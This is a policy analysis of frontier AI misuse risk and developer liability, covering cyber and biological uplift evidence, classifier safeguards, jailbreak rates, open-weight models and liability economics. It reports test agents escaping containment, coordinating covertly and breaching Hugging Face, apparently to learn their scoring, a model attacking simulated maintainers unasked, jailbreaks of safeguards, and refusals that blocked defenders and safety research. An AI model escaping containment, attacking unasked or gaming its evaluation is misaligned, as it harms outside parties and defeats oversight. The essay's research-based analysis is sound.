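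Other recent disruptions provide even less support. Microsoft 365, American air traffic and several large banks all suffered outages in the days around the FBI's warning about ARTEX. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence linking them to the program. In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled a late-November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, but IBTimes UK cautions that this is not yet a forensic finding. Benefit payments continued as normal.

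The lack of a clear billion-dollar case deserves some weight, because investigators and journalists have good reason to look for one. But investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used, and only 119 of the 289 cases in the online ledger include a model's name. The newest models have also been out for only a short time. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, with safeguards and restrictions on its strongest cyber features, so losses up to November are weak evidence of what criminals could do with full access to a similar model.

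### The Hugging Face breach

The best-known AI attack of 2026 came from a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI, not from misuse. In July, agents in the test escaped their supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test would score them. OpenAI discovered on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, that its own agents had probably been responsible.

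The breach hit Hugging Face, a real company on the open internet, so it avoids the objection that laboratory tests use artificial targets. It also shows that a leading developer failed to contain its agents and to notice promptly what they had done. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI later stopped some of its training and restarted its largest run only on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements.

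But the breach is weak evidence of what a criminal could do with a customer account. The agents worked inside OpenAI, in a test designed to draw out their hacking ability, and no customer was instructing them. Checks on customers would not have stopped the breach, so a legislator who wants to prevent incidents like this should look first at how companies isolate and monitor their own experiments.

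Models have also exceeded their instructions in simulations. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes an AISI test in which the model attacked simulated volunteers who maintain open-source software. The Next Web reported in September that Astra did this unasked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A customer using a model for a lawful purpose could one day cause serious harm this way, without any criminal intent.

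### The same skill in defenders' hands

Narayanan and Kapoor's hope that defenders will use AI to find flaws first has some experimental support. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a contest, ending in August 2025, in which seven teams built AI systems to search software for 70 flaws the organisers had hidden. The systems found 54 and repaired 43, at about $152 per fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. The models available then were much weaker than today's.

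A software maker also has the source code and can search it for flaws before each release. Anthropic tried to use this advantage when it announced Mythos Preview, committing more than $100 million to an initiative to secure critical software, as Epoch AI notes.

Slow patching remains the weak point, however. The NCSC now advises organisations to install fixes within hours, which many small clinics could not manage. The FBI says ARTEX is particularly good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services, whose owners are least likely to be using AI to search for flaws. OpenAI, Anthropic and others warned of a "limited window" for defenders in an open letter with more than 100 signatories, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*.

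So the balance probably differs between targets. Large software companies and banks may end up safer than before, because they can afford constant testing and quick repairs. Organisations with old equipment and no security staff will probably be worse off for some years. The worrying case for a catastrophe is a neglected system that many others depend on. In one example from the FBI's warning, attackers used ARTEX to compromise customers of ConnectWise, a backup service, and gained access to more than 2,250 organisations further down the chain.

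### Cheap attacks and rare disasters

AI can raise the risk of a catastrophe just by making attacks cheaper. Opponents of new duties often cite the finding that it has done this without giving criminals new abilities. To see how lower costs raise the risk, suppose 100 criminal groups each spend $10,000 a year on break-ins, and one break-in in 100,000 causes a disaster. At $1,000 per break-in, the groups carry out 1,000 a year in total, and the yearly chance of a disaster is about 1%. At $50, they carry out 20,000, and the chance rises to about 18%.

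These numbers are invented, except for the $50, which covers the AI but not the hacker's time. The example assumes that a cheap break-in is as dangerous as an expensive one. That is doubtful, because automated tools tend to find poorly guarded systems, and breaking into many of those, like SharkNinja's support site, doesn't lead to anything more serious. If cheap break-ins were twenty times less likely to end in disaster, their greater number would not raise the risk. The ConnectWise case suggests that the true difference is somewhere between none and twentyfold.

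OpenAI's own rating and AISI's published tests strengthen the case that serious cyber misuse is foreseeable, but supporters of accountability cannot fairly claim that a model has already enabled a criminal catastrophe.

The light-touch camp can fairly reply that duties on American developers would do little about criminals who use DeepSeek. In the $2 billion case, the outcome might depend on which flaws the group exploited. If they were old flaws that the software's users had failed to fix, a freely available model would probably have found them too. If finding them took original research like Astra's in Zero Energy, today the group would have needed a frontier model.

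That distinction will not last long for any given level of ability. AISI found that the gap between open-weight models and the frontier on cyber tasks had narrowed since 2025, when it measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. Haigh now estimates the gap at 4 to 6 months and expects open models comparable to Astra to appear during 2027. Duties on frontier developers would therefore mainly give defenders a few months to repair important software.

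## Evidence on biological misuse: how much frontier models add

No biological attack that relied on AI has come to light, so researchers estimate how much models help from experiments, written tests and expert judgement. This evidence is better in one respect than the evidence on cyberattacks, because some researchers have measured uplift directly.

### From intention to attack

To start an outbreak, someone has to choose a pathogen, acquire it or the means to make it, produce enough of it in a form that works, and release it where it will infect people. Written help is most useful for choosing and planning. A model can summarise research papers, explain unfamiliar terms and point out gaps in a plan. Production is mostly manual work with living material, and a beginner's cells can die even when the instructions are correct and the beginner follows them.

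Beginners lack tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain from practice and find hard to put into words. A textbook alone cannot teach someone to work out why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix the next one, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera explains why a series of difficult steps protects the public. If an attack takes seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, it succeeds less than 1% of the time. Olvera thinks AI helps substantially with finding materials but not with the manual steps that follow.

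The same multiplication is less reassuring if models help with every step. Raising the chance of success at one step from 50% to 70% lifts the overall chance from 0.8% to 1.1%, but raising it at all seven lifts the overall chance to 8.2%, about ten times the original figure. Real steps do not have independent, even odds of success, and an attacker can often repeat one that fails. Still, the danger depends heavily on whether models help with the laboratory work itself.

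### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial on this question. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the companies' safety classifiers, so refusals should have hindered the AI group less than they would ordinary customers.

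The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence, though all the materials were harmless. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff taught the participants laboratory safety and gave them all four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to groups. After that, the participants worked without help from staff. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

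Four people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five who had only the internet. The researchers and outside forecasters had expected a very different result.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Prediction by specialists and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

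Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that, with so few successes, a couple of lucky participants could have changed the results. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial with such low success rates would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks.

The results for individual tasks look slightly different. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a gap just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Across four of the tasks, it was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled the results and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models of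 that time might have made novices somewhat less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, helped fund the trial, as did Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped design and run it. A finding that models add little suits those companies. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main outcome in advance and kept the assessors blind, which left little room to bias the result.

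Even the estimate of 1.4 would make it hard for victims to prove causation in court. If it held for whole attacks, 140 people would succeed with a model for every 100 who would succeed without one. The model would have made the difference for 40 of those 140, or 29%, and victims normally have to show a probability of more than 50%. They would need evidence about the particular attacker, such as chat logs in which a model solved a problem he had been unable to solve.

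### Why the result settles little about current models

The participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and developers have released several generations since. How much newer models would change the result depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked manual skill, a better chatbot would make little difference.

The novices had trouble with the models' advice as well as with the manual work. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations for the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, and found that the models had often given wrong advice. In one illustration, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong materials and the wrong method, while a 2026 model gets both right.

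The reanalysis involved no new laboratory work, and a beginner with correct advice may still lack the manual skill to follow it. Both groups in the original trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from text. Another limitation is that SecureBio exists to reduce biological risk, and its staff had helped with the original study. The reanalysis is good evidence that one obstacle has shrunk, but it does not show how many novices would succeed today.

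Other features of the trial could have made AI look less useful than it is. The participants were paid volunteers who could not study at home, and 40% of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, also questions their motivation and their skill with the models. A determined attacker could spend a year on the task. But Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to join the steps together. An attacker would have to handle all of this and then release the pathogen.

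Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models. Such trials are slow. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), written by one of the trial's co-authors, says the trial took a team of four more than a year. A legislature that waits for laboratory proof will therefore usually get results for models that developers have already replaced.

### Tests that models pass and virologists fail

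Written tests are much quicker, and their results are far more alarming. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, novices with AI scored 28%, and the newest models at the time scored 55% to 61% on their own. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that most of the questions need images, so a result on the text-only part does not describe performance on the whole test.

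SecureBio made the questions difficult, and in a real laboratory an expert could repeat the experiment or ask a colleague, so an expert who scores 22% is not incompetent. But the test covers some of the practical troubleshooting that sceptics say a chatbot cannot provide.

The trial shows that a model's score on expert questions may be a poor guide to how much it helps novices. According to METR, o3 beat 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialities. The novices in Cambridge had o3 for the whole eight weeks and were no more likely to finish the core tasks. They may not have known what to ask, and they had no way to recognise a bad answer.

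Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied novices working on biology problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. *Novice Uplift?*, a sceptical commentary, gives the underlying accuracies as about 17% with AI and 5% without. Those figures imply a smaller multiple, and they mean that the AI group was still wrong about five times out of six.

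The data company Scale AI led that study with SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley. Zhang has since moved to OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Neither connection gives much reason to doubt the scores. The main limitation is that someone who can answer correctly on a screen may still be unable to produce a live virus.

### What developers have concluded about their own models

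Leading developers set capability thresholds and promise stronger safeguards for models that reach them. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model is "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI first applied the rating in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, as a precaution and without definite evidence that the model could provide such help.

OpenAI's definition compares the model with the tools people had in 2021. The model's help therefore counts towards its rating even if a rival's chatbot would help equally well today, though such help would not prove causation in court.

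Anthropic uses a lower threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it treated only the lower threshold as reached. It also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Anthropic also has evidence on trained people, whom the Cambridge trial left out. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which biologists with doctorates planned dangerous work. Those with AI earned about 64% of the marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. None of the plans was fully workable. A trained biologist already has much of the tacit skill that a novice lacks and can spot a wrong answer, so AI may improve a biologist's chances more than a novice's. No public trial seems to have tested this in a laboratory.

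These ratings are more than marketing, because a high one obliges the company to pay for safeguards that some customers dislike.

The companies describe their released products more reassuringly. In April 2026, specialists who test chatbots for AI companies told the New York Times that several chatbots had given them detailed answers about obtaining, altering and spreading pathogens (SFist, *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons*, 2026). David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said one chatbot had answered questions he had not thought to ask. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. Their reply does not flatly contradict the ratings, which concern what a model could do without safeguards, but the ratings make it harder for a developer to call biological misuse unforeseeable.

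### Few attackers, and information anyone can find

Sceptics also doubt that many people would use such help. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, argues in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people have no wish to commit terrorism, and that the few who do seldom have the biological expertise or resources.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also observes that few people have both the motive and the skill to carry out such an attack, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if this is the main reason the public is safe, a tool that supplies the skill removes the protection. The Cambridge trial tried to measure how much of the skill models supply, and found that in 2025 they did not supply much.

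Scientists at SecureBio think tacit skill is a weaker barrier than sceptics assume. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support, because more than half of the novices without AI taught themselves to grow cells, which specialists had expected to be hard without a mentor. It also supports the sceptics, because assembling DNA and producing a virus were harder than the researchers had expected.

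Experiments have produced mixed results on the claim that the information is already public. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that getting a complete answer to a typed question is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. Zhang and colleagues' results support this for work at a computer. In the laboratory experiment, where both groups could search the internet, also having a model made no clear difference to whether participants finished. Some legal definitions of catastrophic risk exclude help that merely repeats public information, but neither experiment can show which help should be excluded.

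### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Many sceptics would rather place controls at the point where someone needs physical materials. Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. Before making an order, a supplier can compare it with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks protect the public whichever AI model the customer has used.

American suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since the 2000s. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs one of these suppliers, calls the arrangement largely an honour system, because a supplier that skips the checks may win the order. The problem is real, even though Gammack has a commercial interest in rules that bind his competitors. He also warns that AI may help people design sequences that current databases do not recognise.

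NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a stricter policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that print it, from suppliers that screen orders with government-verified software. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded laboratories or individuals, so it is unlikely to apply to a would-be terrorist.

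Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, welcomed the new US policy on synthetic DNA but thinks a determined buyer could get round parts of it, as 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that people can alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA. She would also spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals.

Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to every supplier, but neither had passed when NTI wrote on 12 November. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June calling for such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). They would benefit if the burden of prevention fell on another industry, but they are right that suppliers are a good place for a check. Screening there also doesn't require AI models to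 refuse their customers' questions.

Duties on developers can still help when DNA suppliers screen orders. A developer that hosts its own model may see weeks of questions leading up to an order, while the supplier sees only the order itself. Screening also cannot stop an attacker who never needs to order DNA.

### A small chance of enormous harm

Supporters of accountability can accept most of the sceptics' points and still want safeguards, because a successful attack could kill so many people. Suppose the yearly chance of somebody releasing a pathogen that kills a million people is 1 in 10,000 without AI, and that models raise it by 40%. The models then add 40 expected deaths a year. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure American agencies use to judge safety rules, those deaths amount to a loss of $400 million a year. A safeguard costing $200 million a year would be worth buying if it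 removed more than half of the added risk.

If the starting chance is 1 in a million, the same calculation gives $4 million a year, and the safeguard would cost more than it saves. Nobody knows which starting figure is closer to the truth. Successful biological attacks have been too rare to provide a reliable rate, and the trial measured only how much models change the odds for novices. A second trial with 2026 models would improve the estimate of that change, but the number of people with both the motive and the patience to attempt an attack would still be a guess.

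## Whether developers can prevent misuse, and at what cost

Making developers answer for misuse will protect the public only if developers can do something to prevent it. Prevention also matters in court, because victims who sue for negligence must point to a precaution that a careful company would have taken and the developer did not. Leading developers now use several kinds of safeguard, all of which let some attackers through and get in the way of some honest customers.

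### How the safeguards work

The most basic safeguard is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests by giving it examples and rewarding it for declining them. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, but it makes refusal more likely without guaranteeing it. The model also can judge a request only by what is in the conversation. The Chinese group in Anthropic's 2025 case exploited this by claiming to work for a security firm.

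A developer can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training text. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), this can be powerful, but experiments with it are expensive, error-prone and slow.

Filters are separate programs that check the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's 2025 version, which used one filter on the customer's question and another on the model's answer. Testers got past it with questions and answers that each looked harmless on their own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that reads the answer together with the question while the model is still writing, and can stop it partway.

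The first check, called a probe, uses very little computing. It takes numbers the model has already calculated while writing, adds them up with different weights, and turns the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. To save computing, only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, go on to a larger filter.

Account monitoring can catch misuse that no single conversation reveals. The developer compares an account's requests over days or weeks, and can restrict or close the account. OpenAI makes GPT-6 Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk. But monitoring needs records, and some business customers have terms under which the developer keeps none. In November 2026 Anthropic opened a public trial of a tool for these customers (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). The tool looks for misuse spread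 across many requests, while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. It should help a company catch a rogue employee or a stolen login, but if the customer itself is the criminal, it will help only if Anthropic sees the warnings too.

Identity checks make bans harder to evade, because without them a banned criminal can open another account. They also let a developer reserve sensitive features for people with a good reason to use them, although a criminal can still steal a login or set up a front company. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, treats controlling access as one of five main safeguard practices.

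Developers have begun to restrict access to their most dangerous features. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers at first and to more defenders later, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Anthropic offers the same underlying model in two versions, the public Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos, which has fewer filters, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. Under arrangements like these, the criminals in the $2 billion case would have got the more restricted version because they bought ordinary access.

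### How often the safeguards fail

The most detailed figures on filters come from Anthropic's own tests. Cunningham and colleagues tested four filter designs by offering rewards to people who could get past them. They counted a flaw as serious if a single method drew out answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

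| Filter design | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Customer queries refused | Serious flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for question and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One filter reading both together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

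The first row shows a later build of the 2025 design. The original refused an extra 0.38% of conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. If the later build cost about as much, the newest filters would add less than 1% to running costs, or roughly $80 million a year for a developer that spends $10 billion a year running its models.

There is much stronger evidence that the cost fell than that the rate of flaws did. The newest design's rate is calculated from a single flaw, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. Experts outside the reward programme also found "universal jailbreaks", methods that get past the safeguards on most harmful requests in a field, for the design that combines a small filter with a larger one. This took them substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique for finding universal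 jailbreaks in even the best-defended systems.

Bypassing a model's safeguards can make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two bypass methods on Claude Opus 4, its score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. They expect attackers to find methods that reduce performance less.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber misuse requests in its own set of attempts to trick the model, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a criminal can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, twenty attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success. A developer therefore also needs to notice repeated refusals and act on them.

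Outside testers have also found that safeguards are getting harder to break. AISI once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak and later needed several hours, according to Computer Weekly's summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI still found a way past every system it tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the nonprofit FAR.AI, an AISI tester says that the latest models from some companies take about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. He attributes the improvement mainly to effort and investment, not to more capable models.

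That finding could matter a great deal in a negligence case, because courts often compare a company's precautions with those of its rivals. If a rival's safeguards last ten times as long because the rival worked harder on them, a developer will struggle to argue that it did all it could.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran a less technical test in spring 2026. Its staff posed as ordinary users and tried to plan a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four systems at first refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts. The investigators still got usable help from each in under 12 hours and judged the resulting plans largely viable, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

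The GAO's test is good evidence that a determined person could get past the safeguards of the time, but weaker evidence about the danger. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had helped more than an ordinary web search would have, and the GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful. OpenAI later gave Astra the requests behind 325 of the responses and reported more refusals, but nobody independent has checked this, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. One company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended, which would have been too late to stop a real attacker from getting the information.

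Outsiders still know little about how safeguards perform in ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence as limited and notes that developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

### What honest customers lose

A refusal rate of 0.05% means only one query in 2,000, and some of those queries may deserve refusal. But the refusals can be concentrated on a few people. Suppose one query in 1,000 comes from a scientist with a good reason to study dangerous pathogens, and half of all refusals fall on those scientists. The filter would refuse a quarter of their queries, while almost nobody else would notice it. This risk is realistic, because Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger filter did.

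In cybersecurity, the burden of safeguards falls on defenders. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its safeguards would cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" and sometimes stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security, but it did not estimate how often. Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty* that restrictive models slow down security teams during an attack. Bianco writes for Cisco Talos, whose parent company sells security products, but the complaint is plausible because defenders often have to ask a model the same questions as intruders.

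Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI, a nonprofit trying to measure the model's dangers, could not finish a cyber test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Refusals that should hinder criminals therefore also got in the way of safety research.

Developers can sometimes reduce both unsafe responses and unnecessary refusals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Restricting release involves a harder choice about who gets access. If only selected organisations get the strongest cyber tools, a large bank may be included while the small company that maintains its payment software is not.

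### Open-weight models

Most of these safeguards depend on the developer controlling access to the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot monitor users, ban them or recall the copies. Refusal training stays in the model, but people who have the weights can often remove it easily, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026. The model refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses.

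Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more promising here, because a user cannot draw out knowledge the model never acquired. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well on open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo the protection.

The danger therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index of general ability, slightly longer than it found in October 2025. AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months in cyber ability. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, and the higher one from simulated networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

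*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that the real gap is almost twice as long as public tests indicate, because open models do worse on private tests. AISI also cautions that its result does not predict how soon open models will match the leap that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Closed developers may have some influence over the lag. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on the output of American models without permission, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If the suspicion is right, an American developer that prevented such copying would slow the spread of dangerous abilities as well as protect its business.

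### A head start for defenders, or misuse moved elsewhere

The lag suggests that safeguards on closed models give defenders time. Over a few months in 2026, security researchers using AI developed a way to attack PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites whose language outsiders can identify. A team led by an OpenAI initiative developed the fixes, which came out on 21 October. Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, then detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaws, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84*. A few months in which only defenders can do such research could prevent many break-ins, provided that website owners install the fixes.

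Opponents of new duties conclude instead that rules on closed models would only move misuse to other models. A criminal whom Claude refuses can switch to DeepSeek, which many users of the attack tool ARTEX already use. The refusals would then inconvenience honest customers without reducing the number of attacks.

Each conclusion is right about different abilities, because safeguards on closed models delay misuse only when it requires abilities that open models don't yet have. A sensible rule would require the strictest safeguards for new abilities and let developers relax them later.

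The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks that works in a similar way. A jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if it gives attackers nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft before then. A finished version could help a judge decide whether a lapse was serious or merely embarrassing.

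A few months help much less against a biological attack, because a new vaccine usually takes longer. Once an open model can give serious help with a pathogen, no later safeguard can remove that ability. For biology, the more important decision is therefore whether to publish the weights, and the ARCH Act's five-year liability for open-weight models would put legal pressure on developers making that decision. American victims might still struggle to collect damages from a Chinese company.

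Open weights have defensive uses too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the breach by OpenAI's agents, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch that this was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. That is a good point, but it also applies to a dangerous closed model if criminals can get past its safeguards.

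### What developers have already foreseen

A developer's own publications would make it difficult to argue in a lawsuit that nobody could have foreseen the misuse. In June 2025 OpenAI described how it was strengthening safeguards as its models approached its "High" rating for biology. In September 2026, before releasing Astra, OpenAI named two ways the model could cause severe cyber harm, the first being "Malicious actors using the model."

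Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, not only OpenAI, had outlined measures against misuse by July 2025, according to the Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). Developers' reports on their models now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*.

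These documents predict kinds of attack. That is usually enough to make a harm foreseeable, because courts generally ask whether a company could foresee the type of harm, not every detail of how it happened. A company would have a better argument that it could not foresee the harm if competent tests had missed the model's dangerous ability.

A developer can foresee a danger without being careless about it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers now use their safeguard tests to estimate the risk that remains. A victim's lawyer could present such an estimate as proof that the company knew people might die, while the company could present it as proof that it had measured the danger and reduced it. If juries mostly sided with the lawyer, developers would have a reason to write less down.

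Silence is a poor defence, however, because courts in negligence cases also consider what a reasonable company would have known. A developer that never tested its model could not easily plead ignorance if its competitors had tested theirs and published the results. In the $2 billion case, the shops and clinics would probably find foreseeability easier to prove than causation. They would have to show that a precaution the developer neglected, such as monitoring that linked an account's requests over several weeks, would probably have stopped this group.

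## Whether regulation and liability slow innovation

People who say that rules slow innovation may mean one of three things. Companies may do less research or launch fewer products. They may do as much but redirect their work, for example toward safer designs. Or the work may move to companies and countries that the rules do not reach. Legislatures often want a change of direction, but a move abroad could leave the public exposed to the danger without the benefit.

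Economists have found examples of all three in other industries, but the industries they studied had many companies and frequent, familiar harms. Frontier AI has a few very large developers, and the proposed duties concern disasters that may never happen.

### Liability and research spending

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) examined whether large American manufacturers with higher liability costs did more or less research. At the average level of liability in the sample, these costs raised research spending as a share of sales by 15%. They reduced innovation only at very high levels. A company that has to pay for injuries has a reason to look for safer designs, until the payments would cancel out the profit from a new product.

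A weakness of the comparison is that companies that do a lot of research may pay more for insurance simply because their products are new. *Tort Reform and Innovation*, a study of medical malpractice by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, largely avoids this problem by using changes in state law. Some states capped what injured patients could recover for pain and suffering, and others did not. Patenting of medical instruments was about 14% lower where caps applied, the opposite of what we would expect if liability discouraged invention. Doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that make treatment safer, and inventors respond to that demand.

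Both studies are evidence against the claim that liability generally suppresses innovation. For frontier AI, the effect depends largely on where a rule falls in Viscusi and Moore's range. Negligence suits over ordinary harms would probably fall in the low or middle part, while strict liability for a catastrophe could fall at the very high end, as in the earlier example of the developer that withheld a useful model.

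Lawsuits already under way can also delay new products. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading medical-device companies from 1995 to 2020. A company facing mass litigation over one type of device was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product of that type while the litigation lasted, which was about seven years on average. Other companies selling the same type of device also applied less often, but the drop was smaller. Applications recovered soon after the litigation ended. The companies' other products were unaffected, their patenting did not fall, and the devices they introduced during and after the litigation were safer.

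Device makers could carry on with their other products, but a frontier developer may depend on one family of models for most of its income. Seven years is also far longer than a model stays current. Galasso and Luo add that victims' lawyers may treat a redesign as proof that the original was defective, so defence lawyers advise care before changing a product during a lawsuit. After an attack, the public would want a developer to repair its filters the same day, so a legislature that expands liability should make clear that victims cannot use such a repair against the company.

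### When a supplier withdraws

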